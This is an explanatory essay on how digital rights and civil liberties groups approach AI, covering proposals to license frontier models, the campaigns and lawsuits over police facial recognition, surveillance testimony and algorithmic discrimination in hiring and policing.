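# Digital rights and civil liberties groups on AI: their priorities and their objections to licensing frontier models

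## The groups and what it means to license a frontier model

Digital rights and civil liberties groups are non-profit organisations that defend privacy, free expression and equal treatment through lawsuits, lobbying and public campaigns. Their work on artificial intelligence began with facial recognition, surveillance and automated decisions about people's jobs, benefits or liberty. Since 2023 they have also faced proposals to license frontier models, which would require a company to get the government's permission before training or releasing one of the most powerful AI models. Supporters of licensing mostly worry about catastrophes, such as AI that helps people make biological weapons or that nobody can control. Among the organisations described below, the Electronic Frontier Foundation has argued most explicitly against licensing, but its opposition doesn't show what the others think.

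### The organisations

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), founded in 1920, is the oldest of the groups. It is mainly a litigating organisation, with a national office and affiliates across the states. Before it worked on AI, it was known for cases on free speech, racial equality, police powers and, after 2001, government surveillance.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) was founded in 1990 and is based in San Francisco. In *Comments of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2025), EFF told the US National Science Foundation that it works through impact litigation (lawsuits chosen to change the law), policy analysis, grassroots activism and building technology. Its early fights were over encryption, online speech and copyright. In the 1990s it backed the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, who sued over the State Department's requirement of a licence to export encryption software,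 so EFF objected to government permits for code before it took an interest in AI.

Access Now grew out of the disputed Iranian election of 2009, when activists abroad helped protesters stay online. It campaigns internationally against internet shutdowns and runs a helpline for journalists and activists whose devices or accounts are attacked. European Digital Rights (EDRi), set up in 2002, is a network of European associations with an office in Brussels. It works mainly on EU legislation. Before AI, that meant data protection, compulsory retention of phone and internet records, and copyright enforcement.

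Four more organisations matter to the story:

- The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), which former EFF staff set up in Washington in 1994, works on internet policy through negotiation with officials and companies more than through lawsuits.
- The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), also in Washington and also from 1994, pursues privacy through public-records suits and complaints to regulators.
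- AlgorithmWatch, in Berlin, has investigated automated decision-making since it started in the mid-2010s, so it had no "before AI" to speak of.
- The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) defended speech on American campuses from 1999 and widened its remit to speech in general in 2022.

### Frontier models and the ladder of controls

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. A frontier model may no longer be one a year later, so a law needs a more measurable criterion. This is usually the amount of computation used in training, counted in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

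Training produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model behaves. Salvador (2024) explains in *Certified Safe* that the weights fit in what is effectively one computer file. Anyone who has that file is in much the same position as if they had trained the model themselves. Most leading developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, but others release models with open weights, which anyone can download, run and modify. The developer cannot call those copies back.

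Governments can intervene at several levels of severity, and much confusion in this debate comes from people calling all of them "licensing".

| Control | What the developer must do | Can the government stop a release in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish information about the model | No |
| Registration | File information with a regulator | Usually only if the developer fails to file |
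| Mandatory testing or audit | Have the model checked against a standard | Not unless the law makes release depend on the result |
| Licensing | Apply, and wait for permission | Yes |
| Ban | Refrain altogether | The law has already done so |

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence, Gailmard and colleagues (2024) compared disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, but not bans. They give New York City's law on bias audits for hiring software as an example of auditing and the EU's AI Act as an example of registration. California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would not have required a licence either.

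The distinction between registration and licensing matters most here, but it is blurry. Guha and colleagues describe registration as close to ticking a box, so that the government knows who is doing what and can respond when something goes wrong. A licence requires review and deliberation before the activity becomes legal. But they also cite pesticides in the United States, which companies "register" but the Environmental Protection Agency approves only after weighing costs against benefits, so this registration is in effect a licence. A better test than the label is what happens if the agency never answers. The rule is a licence if the developer has to keep waiting, and some form of notification if the developer may go ahead.

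### How a licence would work, step by step

A licence can apply at more than one stage. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, 2023) separated a licence to deploy a model widely from a licence to develop it, and suggested that the second might also be needed because someone could steal or leak a model before its release. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) added a licence for the hardware. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer it to customers.

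Salvador's *Certified Safe* has the most detailed licensing design. It draws on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new aircraft types, and would put a "Federal AI Administration" in charge. No government has adopted the design, but it shows what each step of licensing would require.

A plan to train a model with more than 10^26 floating-point operations triggers the process. A developer reports its planned computation, and models well below the threshold drop out. No existing model had exceeded it in August 2024, when Salvador wrote. The agency could still include a model slightly under the threshold or one with an unusual design, which gives officials some discretion from the start. They would probably need it, because computation is an imperfect proxy for ability. Salvador notes that a model from late 2023 with 7 billion parameters outperformed the best model of 2021,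 which had 280 billion. Increasingly capable models can therefore stay below a fixed threshold. Developers may also design around it. Guha and colleagues give the example of Nvidia, which made slower chips to stay below the limits in US export controls.

The developer applies for a licence before training starts. It submits the model's full design and training data, its safety measures, and a timetable showing how much computation each phase will use. It must also predict how capable the model will be at successive checkpoints during training, and show that the data centre can resist theft. A board of independent machine-learning experts and agency officials reviews the application, examining the predictions most closely. Training without the board's authorisation would be illegal.

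Evaluation then runs alongside training and continues after it. If the model turns out much stronger than predicted, the board can order tighter security or halt the training run. Meanwhile, the agency and the developer draw up a list of requirements for this model and plan experiments to show that it meets each one. The developer runs the experiments. The agency gets full access to the weights and repeats a sample of the experiments, preferably without announcing which.

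The tests a model must pass to get a licence are the weakest part of the design, as Salvador acknowledges. Aviation requirements are extremely specific. An emergency lighting unit, for example, must provide the required light for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. Nobody has a comparable list for a general-purpose model, whose dangerous uses may be unknown when the list is written. Smith, who also favours licensing, wrote in early 2024 that the science of evaluating AI was in its infancy. If tests cannot determine whether a model should be licensed, officials have to use their own judgement, and to a civil liberties lawyer that is a different kind of system from one in which a product passes or fails a known test.

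The board checks whether the evidence satisfies every requirement and, if so, issues a document that permits release under stated terms. The deadline for this decision matters a good deal. The US drug law of 1938 gave the Food and Drug Administration only 60 days to block a new medicine, and Congress lengthened that to 180 days in 1962. Reviews of new drugs now take six to ten months. Developers were releasing a new generation of models every year or two when Salvador wrote, so a review of that length would take up a large part of a model's commercial life. Salvador proposes that developers submit evidence as it arrives and that the agency check it then, so that less remains to be done at the end.

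The conditions could limit where and how the developer offers the model and require the developer to maintain security. Smith would also require monitoring of the model's inputs and outputs to catch dangerous behaviour after release. This would amount to a legal duty to monitor what users type, which organisations that work mainly on privacy would find hard to support.

Revocation would work like grounding an aircraft, with the agency ordering a recall if a danger appears later. Salvador argues that any regulator that can force recalls effectively controls release too, and is "an approval regulator in all but name". But while a company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, it can't recall open weights from thousands of other people's machines, so a licence for an open model has real force only before publication.

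Designers of licensing schemes tend to address appeals last. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider the due process risk for an approval scheme negligible, though they advise regulators to specify what entitlement a developer has to build a model and when it begins. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act would fill some of the gap. An agency that wants to withdraw a licence must normally first give written notice and a chance to put things right, and a company can ask a federal court to set aside a final decision as arbitrary. But the notice rule has an exception for public safety, which an AI regulator would almost always give as its reason. Court review is also slow, and if a developer wins after eighteen months, the model may already be obsolete.

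### The American proposals of 2023

The idea reached Congress in the spring of 2023. In April Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, told senators on the Armed Services Committee that "we need a licensing regime". The better-known testimony came on 16 May, when Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, appeared before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) recounts that he urged Congress to set safety standards, require independent audits and create a new agency to license the development of advanced systems. Senator Lindsey Graham, a Republican, liked the idea of "an agency that issues a license and can take it away". Graham and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren then proposed a commission with licensing powers over dominant technology platforms, including those that develop AI. The same year,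 Microsoft published a plan that called for licensing both large models and the data centres that host them. Critics noticed that two of the earliest prominent supporters, OpenAI and Microsoft, would themselves have been applying for the licences.

In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a five-paragraph outline of a broader law, archived by AGORA as *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). An independent oversight body would license companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a company would have to register information about its models and maintain programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit applicants, and would be subject to strict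 conflict-of-interest rules meant to stop industry from capturing it.

The Blumenthal-Hawley outline put facial recognition and frontier models under the same licence, so it was partly use-based regulation (rules on what AI is used for, rather than on building models). It left out most of what the steps in the previous section depend on, including a computing threshold, a deadline for decisions and a route of appeal, so there is only a general proposal with a few conditions to judge.

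Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). Congress enacted neither the framework nor the Warren-Graham bill, which lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Licensing became an issue again in June 2026, when the Trump administration restricted certain releases. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls this "a de facto frontier AI licensing scheme", meaning control that works like a licence although no statute requires one.

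### Permits and copyright licences

"AI licensing" can also refer to copyright, where a licence is permission from a rights holder rather than a government. The dispute there is over whether developers need such permission to train models on books, pictures or music. Guha and colleagues set this sense aside in a footnote, but it is the more prominent one in EFF's writing, so a careless search will turn up objections to copyright licensing that look like opposition to licensing frontier models.

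EFF's comments of March 2025 are the most likely to be mistaken for an objection to licensing frontier models, because one part is headed "AI Licensing". That part is about licences to use copyrighted material. EFF argued that making developers get authorisation from rights holders would favour giant companies that can afford the deals, shut out newcomers without their own stock of training data, and do little for working artists. In its public summary of the comments, EFF made the same argument against "AI licensing schemes" that would "limit the potential of AI development to the highest bidders". An earlier part of the comments does concern rules for models, since EFF asked regulators to "focus on the use in question, not the tool itself", but it does not discuss a government permit either.

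Readers could make the same mistake about EFF's campaign against California's A.B. 412, which Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in February 2025. Under the version of 30 June 2026, set out in the California Legislature's *Generative artificial intelligence* (2025), a rights owner could ask a developer whether its model had used particular registered works. The developer would have 30 days to check its records and send a list of matches. If it failed to do so, the owner could give it a further 30 days' notice to comply, then sue for $1,000 for each day of delay or actual damages, whichever was higher. Nobody would need a permit from the state. In a hearing that CalMatters transcribed, Bauer-Kahan called it a transparency bill and said it neither required payment nor changed copyright law.

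*California's AB 412 Still Demands Developers Do The Impossible* (Mullin, 2026) presented EFF's case against the bill on 4 June, before the last two rounds of amendments. Mullin pointed out that the US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of protected works, and that material on the open web often carries no reliable sign of who owns it. Mullin also argued that large companies would hire lawyers and compliance staff, which independent developers and volunteers could not do. The Assembly had passed the bill by 45 votes to 16 in May 2025, according to LegiScan's *Generative artificial intelligence*, but it stalled in a Senate committee on 13 August 2026.

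Mullin's argument resembles one that people make against government permits, that a fixed burden hurts small developers most and leaves the big ones safer. But it does not automatically apply to permits, because Mullin was objecting to a duty that would fall on hobbyists adapting someone else's model. A permit requirement that starts at 10^26 operations would, at least at first, apply directly to only a handful of very rich companies, and any harm to everyone else would have to be indirect.

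## How facial recognition and surveillance became their first AI issues

The ACLU and EFF had been campaigning against facial recognition for years when Congress began to discuss licences for frontier models in 2023. American police forces were already using the technology, and a lawyer could pay to test it with a credit card.

### How a face search works

A phone that unlocks by facial recognition compares one face with one stored record. The police usually have the harder task of identifying a stranger from a picture. They need what EPIC (2021) calls one-to-many identification, in which software compares an image with a gallery of photos of known people.

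The software first finds the face in the picture and lines it up in a standard position. A neural network then converts it into a template, which is a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. Developers train the network so that two photos of the same person produce similar lists and photos of different people produce dissimilar ones. Finally, the software compares the new template with the stored template for each photo in the database and gives each pair a similarity score.

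The operator can set the software to return only photos that score above a threshold, or to return the ten or fifty best matches whatever their scores. Either way, an investigator has to decide whether any of the candidates is the person in the picture. A higher threshold means fewer false matches but more missed ones. Scores are on the vendor's own scale, so a score of 80% doesn't mean there is an 80% chance that two photos show the same person. How useful a score is to an investigator depends on the quality of the picture, the size of the database and whether the person is in the database.

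### The Rekognition test

Amazon offered a face search tool called Rekognition to the public and marketed it to police forces. One customer was the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon. According to an ACLU timeline (2018), the office warned Amazon in February 2017 that the "ACLU might consider this the government getting in bed with big data". In May 2018 the ACLU published an investigation of Amazon's sales to the police, and two months later it tested Rekognition.

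In *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*, Snow (2018) describes how the ACLU built a database of 25,000 publicly available arrest photos and searched it with a photo of every member of the House and Senate, using the default settings of Amazon's Rekognition software. The software matched 28 members with somebody else's arrest photo. The test cost $12.33, and the ACLU says an independent expert verified it.

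Searching for 535 members of Congress among 25,000 photos takes about 13.4 million comparisons, so 28 false matches is roughly two per million. Even at that low rate, about 5% of the members (28 of 535) were wrongly matched to someone with an arrest record, because each was compared with 25,000 photos. In general, if one comparison produces a false match with probability p, a search of N photos will produce at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. At the ACLU's rate, a search of a million photos would return about two wrong people, and a search of three billion would return about 6,000. An operator therefore needs a much stricter threshold for a large database than for a small one.

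Snow reports that nearly 40% of the false matches were of people of colour, who made up 20% of Congress. If that means 11 of the 28, the software misidentified about 10% of the members of colour and 4% of the white members. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 2% of the time, so it is probably real, although the numbers are small. The test can't show what caused the gap. American arrest photos overrepresent Black people, and software tends to confuse people of the same race and sex, so a Black member of Congress may have had more lookalikes in the database. Police searches of arrest photos have the same imbalance, so this explanation wouldn't make a false match less harmful to the person misidentified.

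Amazon objected to the test's use of the default 80% confidence threshold. In Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018), a spokesperson called 80% acceptable for photos of hot dogs or chairs and said the company advised police to use at least 95%. Matt Wood, a general manager for AI at Amazon's cloud business, then recommended 99%. He reported that Amazon had repeated the test with 30 times as many faces, which would be about 400 million comparisons, and found no misidentifications.

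Amazon's recommendation of a higher confidence threshold is a good reply to the claim that Rekognition can't tell members of Congress from people in arrest photos. It is a weaker one to the ACLU's worry about how the police would use the product, because customers don't have to follow it. The ACLU pointed out that Amazon's figure had moved from 80% to 99% in 48 hours, and that a guide Amazon wrote with Washington County in 2017 had used 85%. A confidential source then told the technology site Gizmodo that the county's searches used no threshold at all. The sheriff's office relied on investigators to review the possible matches, and forbade them to act on a match alone.

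### From the test to bans and lawsuits

Snow called on Congress for a moratorium on police use. Congress didn't enact one, but some cities went further. On 14 May 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to ban its own departments from using facial recognition. The coalition behind the ordinance included EFF and the ACLU of Northern California, according to the latter's *San Francisco Board of Supervisors Approves Historic Face Surveillance Ban*.

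Bloomberg Law's *San Francisco Bans City Use of Facial-Recognition Tech Tools* (2019) traces the ordinance to an incident involving an automated licence-plate reader rather than facial recognition. In 2009 the reader wrongly identified Denise Green's car as stolen, and six police officers forced her to kneel at gunpoint. The city later paid $500,000 to settle the resulting lawsuits.

San Francisco's ban had little effect on the police at first, since the department said it wasn't using facial recognition, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *San Francisco bans city use of facial recognition surveillance technology*. The ban also exempted the airport and the port, and still allowed businesses to use the technology and police to use footage from private cameras (Burt, 2019, *San Francisco passes ban on police and city use*).

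The same ordinance requires city departments to get the supervisors' approval before they acquire or keep using other surveillance technology, according to PBS NewsHour's *San Francisco bans use of facial recognition technology by police* (2019). EFF supported this permit system, so its objection to licensing AI models can't be an objection to all permission requirements. In San Francisco, government departments need approval from elected politicians, whereas a frontier licence would require private developers to get approval from the government.

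Robert Williams, a Black man from a Detroit suburb, became the best-known victim of a false match, in a case the ACLU describes in *Williams v. City of Detroit*. In 2018 someone stole watches from a Detroit shop. The police sent a blurry still from the shop's surveillance video to the Michigan State Police, whose software returned an expired driving-licence photo of Williams as a possible match. Detroit officers put that photo in a lineup and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on the same footage. The contractor picked Williams. A detective then applied for an arrest warrant without telling the magistrate how weak this evidence was, and in January 2020 officers arrested Williams in front of his wife and daughters and held him for thirty hours.

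The software made the first mistake, and everyone after that treated one weak piece of evidence as if it were several. A lineup is especially poor at catching a false match because the software has already searched for the person who looks most like the suspect. A witness who picks out that person may only be confirming the resemblance.

Williams sued in April 2021 with the ACLU's help, and Detroit settled in June 2024 for $300,000, according to *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (White, 2024). The new police rules matter more than the money. According to the ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation's Strongest Police Department Policy*, officers may not arrest anyone solely because of a face search, or because of a lineup that directly follows one. They need independent evidence before they hold such a lineup. The city must also audit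 every case since 2017 in which police used a face search to obtain an arrest warrant, and a federal court can enforce the agreement for four years. The ACLU still considers a ban the best way to avoid abuses. By the time of the settlement, it knew of three wrongful arrests in Detroit that involved face searches, all of Black people.

Clearview AI posed a different problem because it was a private company. It had copied photos from the web without permission and turned them into a searchable database of more than three billion faceprints (templates of faces). The ACLU and several other organisations sued in May 2020 under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires a company to get written consent before capturing a resident's faceprint. DAIL's *ACLU v Clearview AI, Inc* records that Clearview claimed First Amendment protection, among other defences. In the ACLU's view, publishing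 a photo is speech, but extracting a faceprint from it is conduct, which a legislature may regulate. EFF had once fought export controls on code as a restraint on speech, but it supported the ACLU in this case with an amicus brief (an argument from someone who isn't a party to the case).

The judge refused to dismiss the case in August 2021, and the parties settled in May 2022, before any final ruling on the speech defence. Clearview agreed never again to offer its database to most private businesses in the United States, and to stop selling access to anyone in Illinois, including the police, until 2027. Gizmodo pointed out that the settlement didn't stop federal agencies or police forces in other states from using Clearview. These were the customers that most worried civil liberties lawyers. Adam Schwartz of EFF said in Security Management's *Settlement Would Restrict Database Sales, But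 Not Impact Clearview AI’s Overall Business* that other states needed privacy laws like Illinois's, as well as a ban on government use.

### Why lawyers could win these cases

Williams could tell a court exactly how a false match had harmed him. An identifiable victim gives lawyers someone to represent and politicians a reason to act. Green's ordeal helped the case for San Francisco's ordinance in the same way, although it did not involve facial recognition.

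It also helped that the user was normally a government body. The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, binds the police, and a city council can tell its own departments to stop using the technology. Clearview was the exception, so the ACLU needed a state law that most Americans don't have. Williams, by contrast, relied on two laws that aren't about software, the Fourth Amendment and Michigan's general civil rights act, according to MIRS's *Detroit Police Settle Facial Recognition Lawsuit*.

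Evidence was also easy to produce, since anyone could repeat the Rekognition test. Legislators could see what was wrong with the result without understanding neural networks. The test gave campaigners something concrete to show while they waited for a victim to come forward, though it didn't win the later cases. By June 2021, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM had backed away from selling facial recognition to the police, according to Access Now.

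A frontier model that might one day help someone make a biological weapon offers a litigator almost none of this. Nobody has suffered the harm yet, the developer is a private company, and testing for the danger costs far more than $12.33. An organisation that works mainly by representing people who have already been injured can do little about such a danger, even if it is serious. This may partly explain why the ACLU and EFF disagree with supporters of licensing.

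### Europe's ban and its exceptions

European groups concentrated on influencing a new law. Through its Reclaim Your Face campaign, EDRi pressed the EU to ban biometric mass surveillance, the identification or tracking of people in public by their faces or other bodily traits without individual suspicion. In January 2021 the campaign began a European Citizens' Initiative, a procedure that obliges the European Commission to respond if a million people sign.

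The initiative collected 78,092 signatures, according to Reclaim Your Face's *How do we make a change?*, which is less than 8% of what it needed. Reclaim Your Face's *Goodbye ECI, hello AI Act negotiations!* (2022) explains that the organisers had refused to use targeted advertising, which all six initiatives that had succeeded until then had relied on. It counts other results as victories. Members of the campaign helped bring complaints against Clearview under data protection law, and the Italian and Greek authorities each fined the company €20 million. In May 2022, both of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act backed a ban.

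A campaign's account of its own influence should be treated with some caution, and the Commission had already included a limited ban in its first draft of the Act in April 2021. But *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), a scholarly account, also credits EDRi, Access Now and AlgorithmWatch with an important role in protecting fundamental rights. It notes that the final Act contained more prohibitions than the Commission had proposed.

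Access Now took the demand beyond Europe in June 2021 with an open letter that it drafted with EDRi, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and two other organisations. *Ban Biometric Surveillance* calls for an outright ban on these uses in public places by governments and companies, on the ground that no technical or legal safeguard could fully remove the threat. EPIC and AlgorithmWatch signed it. The ACLU and EFF are not on the published list of signatories, but EFF joined Access Now in a 2023 statement, published by the Austrian group epicenter.works, that called on police and companies to stop using facial recognition to watch public places.

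The AI Act gave them part of what they wanted. It forbids the police to use "real-time" remote biometric identification in public places, meaning a system that identifies people as they pass. Article 5 of the Act makes exceptions where the use is strictly necessary:

- to search for missing people or for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
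- to find a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

A court or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also lists a ban on the untargeted scraping of facial images to build databases, which is how Clearview got its photos. But the police may still search recorded footage, which the Act classes as "high-risk" and regulates but does not ban. EDRi called itself "generally lukewarm" about the result in *One year of the AI Act* (2025). It objected especially to the exemption for national security and to weak protection for migrants, and asked national governments to ban the remaining uses themselves.

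Hungary tested the ban within weeks of its coming into force in February 2025. On 18 March its parliament passed amendments that in effect outlawed Budapest Pride and other LGBTQI+ demonstrations. The amendments also let the police use facial recognition for every petty offence, including jaywalking, rather than only those that carried a custodial sentence, according to Civic Space Watch's *HUNGARY*. Anyone who attended a banned march risked a fine of up to €500, eucrim reports. A state institute had already been collecting photos from identity cards and driving licences since 2015 and searching them when the police asked, according to Euronews (2025).

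AlgorithmWatch pointed out that the Act's exceptions don't include petty offences, so the dispute came down to whether Hungary's system worked in "real time". If the police only send footage to the institute later, they could argue that the ban doesn't apply. The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union's *Hungary’s new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act* argues that the system meets the Act's definition of "real time", but no court has decided. More than 40 organisations asked the Commission to investigate, but according to EDRi, EU lawmakers did not intervene. ECNL's *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary* reports that activists saw facial recognition vans at the 2025 marches in Budapest and Pécs.

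Relief came instead from an election in April 2026, when Viktor Orbán's government lost power. The police approved that year's Budapest Pride, and on 4 June prosecutors dropped the charges against the organisers of the 2025 marches. *Hungary* (Wahl, 2026) covers events up to mid-August and reports no repeal of the facial recognition law. ECNL and its partners still want it repealed. A written prohibition did little for the marchers in 2025 while their own government ignored it and the Commission did not intervene. Cases like this give reason to doubt that a licensing agency would be bound by its statute.

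### The police case, and how accurate the software has become

Police forces want facial recognition because an investigation often begins with a picture and no name. Kimberly Del Greco of the FBI told a House committee in 2019 that the technology greatly helps investigators identify and catch criminals and terrorists, Biometric Update reported. John Fabbricatore, a retired immigration enforcement official, made a similar case to Congress more recently, emphasising how quickly officers can confirm who someone is, according to Biometric Update's *Limited use of mobile biometrics, data analysis weakens immigration enforcement*. On this view, a match is only a lead, like an anonymous tip, and a wrong lead does little harm if officers check it before acting.

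The software is also far better than it was. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests commercial algorithms, found in 2018 that the best one missed the right person in about 0.2% of searches of a database of 12 million people, compared with 4% in 2014. NEC, a Japanese supplier, reported an error rate of 0.07% from a NIST test in 2025. These figures come from searches with good photos of people who are in the database. They are a much weaker guide to searches with a blurry still of someone who may not be in it, the kind of search that led to Williams. The improvement also hasn't reached everyone equally. In 2019 NIST found that many algorithms, when comparing one photo with another, produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, though the best algorithms had much smaller gaps.

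CDT accepts some of the police's argument for facial recognition. Jake Laperruque of CDT told Congress in May 2024 that AI can serve homeland security if the government uses it responsibly, in testimony that used facial recognition as its main example (Laperruque 2024). The Detroit settlement similarly lets officers use a match as a lead but requires them to corroborate it. If wrongful arrests were the only problem, better software and rules like Detroit's would solve most of it.

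Errors are only part of the objection to facial recognition. Snow had already said in 2018 that an identification could cost people their freedom "whether accurate or not". A perfect system would never have led the police to Williams, but it would have made it easier to fine people for going to Budapest Pride. The call for a global ban rests mostly on the argument about power, which grows stronger as accuracy improves, even though the argument about error weakens.

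### From faces to everything else the government knows

By 2026 the American groups faced a federal government that wanted more of this technology. The Department of Homeland Security had removed its facial recognition directive from its website in February 2025, and border officials were extending face scans to all foreign travellers, according to Legis1. On 10 June 2026 the ACLU's Kia Hamadanchy testified about government surveillance programmes at an unofficial hearing on "the unconstitutional surveillance state" (Hamadanchy 2026, *Statement of Kia Hamadanchy*).

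EFF had addressed the most capable models directly six days earlier, when its analyst Matthew Guariglia appeared before a House subcommittee on cybersecurity. His written testimony, *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D* (2026), mentions facial recognition only as one of the tools of the Chinese state. It is mainly about what a language model can do with records the government already has. For example, a model could infer without facial recognition that someone belongs to a particular mosque, because they visit its website, respond to its social media posts and carry a phone that is nearby during prayers.

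Guariglia's (2026) opening statement to the subcommittee explains that this would be a change in kind because privacy used to depend largely on how hard surveillance was. Watching one person took a great deal of work and nobody could watch everyone, so the police had to choose whom to watch, and usually needed a reason. AI removes that work, and with it a protection that nobody ever had to write into law. Comparing one more photo in a face search already takes almost no effort, and the same is now true of searching a person's messages, movements and medical history.

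Guariglia also warned that officials would approve a model's conclusions without checking them, for lack of time or interest, and that secrecy would hide the resulting mistakes. Detroit shows that the first fear is realistic. The records there eventually came out in court, but an intelligence agency can classify such records.

EFF asked Congress to pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would stop agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a warrant to collect. The House had passed the bill 219 to 199 in 2024. EFF also wanted reform of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, under which the government obtains communications from private companies and the FBI has searched for Americans' messages without a warrant. Both measures would limit what data the government can feed into a model, whoever built it. According to EFF, Guariglia said the issue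 was "how do we rein in the agencies", not how to rein in AI.

In the same written testimony, Guariglia effectively opposed licensing frontier models, asking Congress to preserve companies' right to release new models "without the need to ask the government for permission" and calling limits on releases neither appropriate nor necessary. The testimony's reason is that the government can deal with new security risks by hardening its own insecure systems. This is a reasonable answer to the danger the subcommittee was discussing, AI that finds flaws in software, because someone can usually fix a flaw once they know about it. It works less well for a model that helps someone make a pathogen, because the human body can't be updated the way software can.

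## How algorithmic discrimination joined the agenda

The groups' early concerns were face searches, which identify people, and software that helps make decisions about them, such as whether to interview an applicant, approve a loan or pay a benefit. Algorithmic discrimination occurs when an automated system causes unjustified worse treatment or outcomes for a protected group (people who share a race, sex, disability or other trait that the law covers). It usually happens without anyone giving the system data on who belongs to which group.

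### How a system discriminates without knowing anyone's race or sex

Developers train a decision system on past cases. Each case has inputs, such as a person's address and work history, and a label, which is the outcome the system learns to predict. Deleting race and sex from the inputs doesn't solve the problem of discrimination.

The labels a system learns from may be biased. A police force that wants to predict crime has records only of the crime it noticed. Suppose two districts each have 100 offences in a year, but the police record 20 in the first and 40 in the second because they patrol the second more heavily. A system trained on those records will rate the second district twice as dangerous. If the police then send more patrols there, they will record more crime, and the next version of the system will learn from those records. MAG-Net (2014), a network of American media activists,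 warned the White House that predictive policing could reinforce racial bias because of decades of heavier policing in communities of colour.

Other inputs can also stand in for the deleted ones. A ZIP code is a good proxy for race in a segregated city, and MAG-Net pointed out that any collection of thousands of data points will contain many such proxies. A developer who removes the ZIP code may still have data on the applicant's school, shops and friends.

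The training data may also include too few people from some groups. A speech recogniser trained almost entirely on hearing people will be poor at transcribing deaf people, whose accents are rare in its training data. The average error rate can hide this. If the software gets 5% of words wrong for hearing speakers and 50% for deaf ones, and one speaker in twenty is deaf, the overall error rate is only about 7%. These figures are invented, but the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) cites a study with close ones, in which several systems got half the words wrong for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers.

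More data won't always make error rates equal, because the same input can be less informative about one group than another. MAG-Net gave the example of people of colour who are excellent credit risks but lack the usual signs of financial health because lenders had long refused them ordinary loans or sold them worse ones. The NIST tests showed that facial recognition also has unequal error rates.

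### What the four-fifths rule can prove

American regulators use a simple test to spot hiring processes that may discriminate, based on guidelines that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies issued in 1978. They divide each group's selection rate, meaning the share of its applicants who get through, by the rate for the most successful group. A ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. If an automated screen passes 60% of men and 40% of women, the ratio is 40 ÷ 60 = 0.67, so the employer would need to explain the gap.

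The ratio alone can't rule out chance. With ten men and ten women, selection rates of 60% and 40% mean six people and four. If an employer picked ten of the twenty at random, a gap at least that large would appear about two times in three. If the employer picked half of a group of a thousand men and a thousand women at random, a gap of 20 percentage points would almost never appear.

A low ratio also does not prove illegal discrimination. US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentional, from disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice produces an unjustified disparity. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) describes the traditional steps of an impact case. The worker first shows that a specific policy caused a significant disparity. The employer can answer that the policy serves a legitimate business purpose, but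 the worker can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists. The 0.67 ratio helps the worker only with the first step. A strength test for firefighters might produce the same ratio and be lawful.

Passing the test doesn't prove much either. A screen that accepts 99% of men and 80% of women passes with a ratio of 0.81, although it rejects women at twenty times the rate of men. The rule also counts only people who applied, so an employer could advertise a job almost exclusively to men, fairly assess the few women who applied, and pass.

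### From principles to a right to test

The ACLU was one of 14 organisations that published the *Civil Rights Principles for the Era of Big Data* in February 2014, during a 90-day White House review of big data. Most of the others were civil rights or media groups, including the NAACP. EFF was not one of the 14. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights said in *Civil and Human Rights Orgs Speak Out for the First Time* (2014) that national civil rights organisations had never before spoken publicly for the people they represented about privacy and big data.

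The principles called for an end to high-tech profiling, fairness in automated decisions, constitutional limits on government databases, control over personal information and protection from inaccurate data. In one background example, a car insurer denied its best rates to people who often drove late at night, which penalised night-shift workers. In another, E-Verify, the government's system for checking whether someone is allowed to work, made more mistakes about naturalised citizens and married women than about other legal workers.

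No law changed as a result, but the ACLU began to treat privacy and discrimination as one problem. The ACLU's *When Big Data Becomes a Civil Rights Problem* (2014) said the principles would guide the organization's work. It also discussed the Chicago police's "heat list" of roughly 400 people whom software had identified as likely to be involved in violent crime. The selection criteria were secret, and a police commander visited at least one man who had committed no crime. The ACLU considered the secret use of personal data a privacy violation and the risk of racial bias a civil rights problem.

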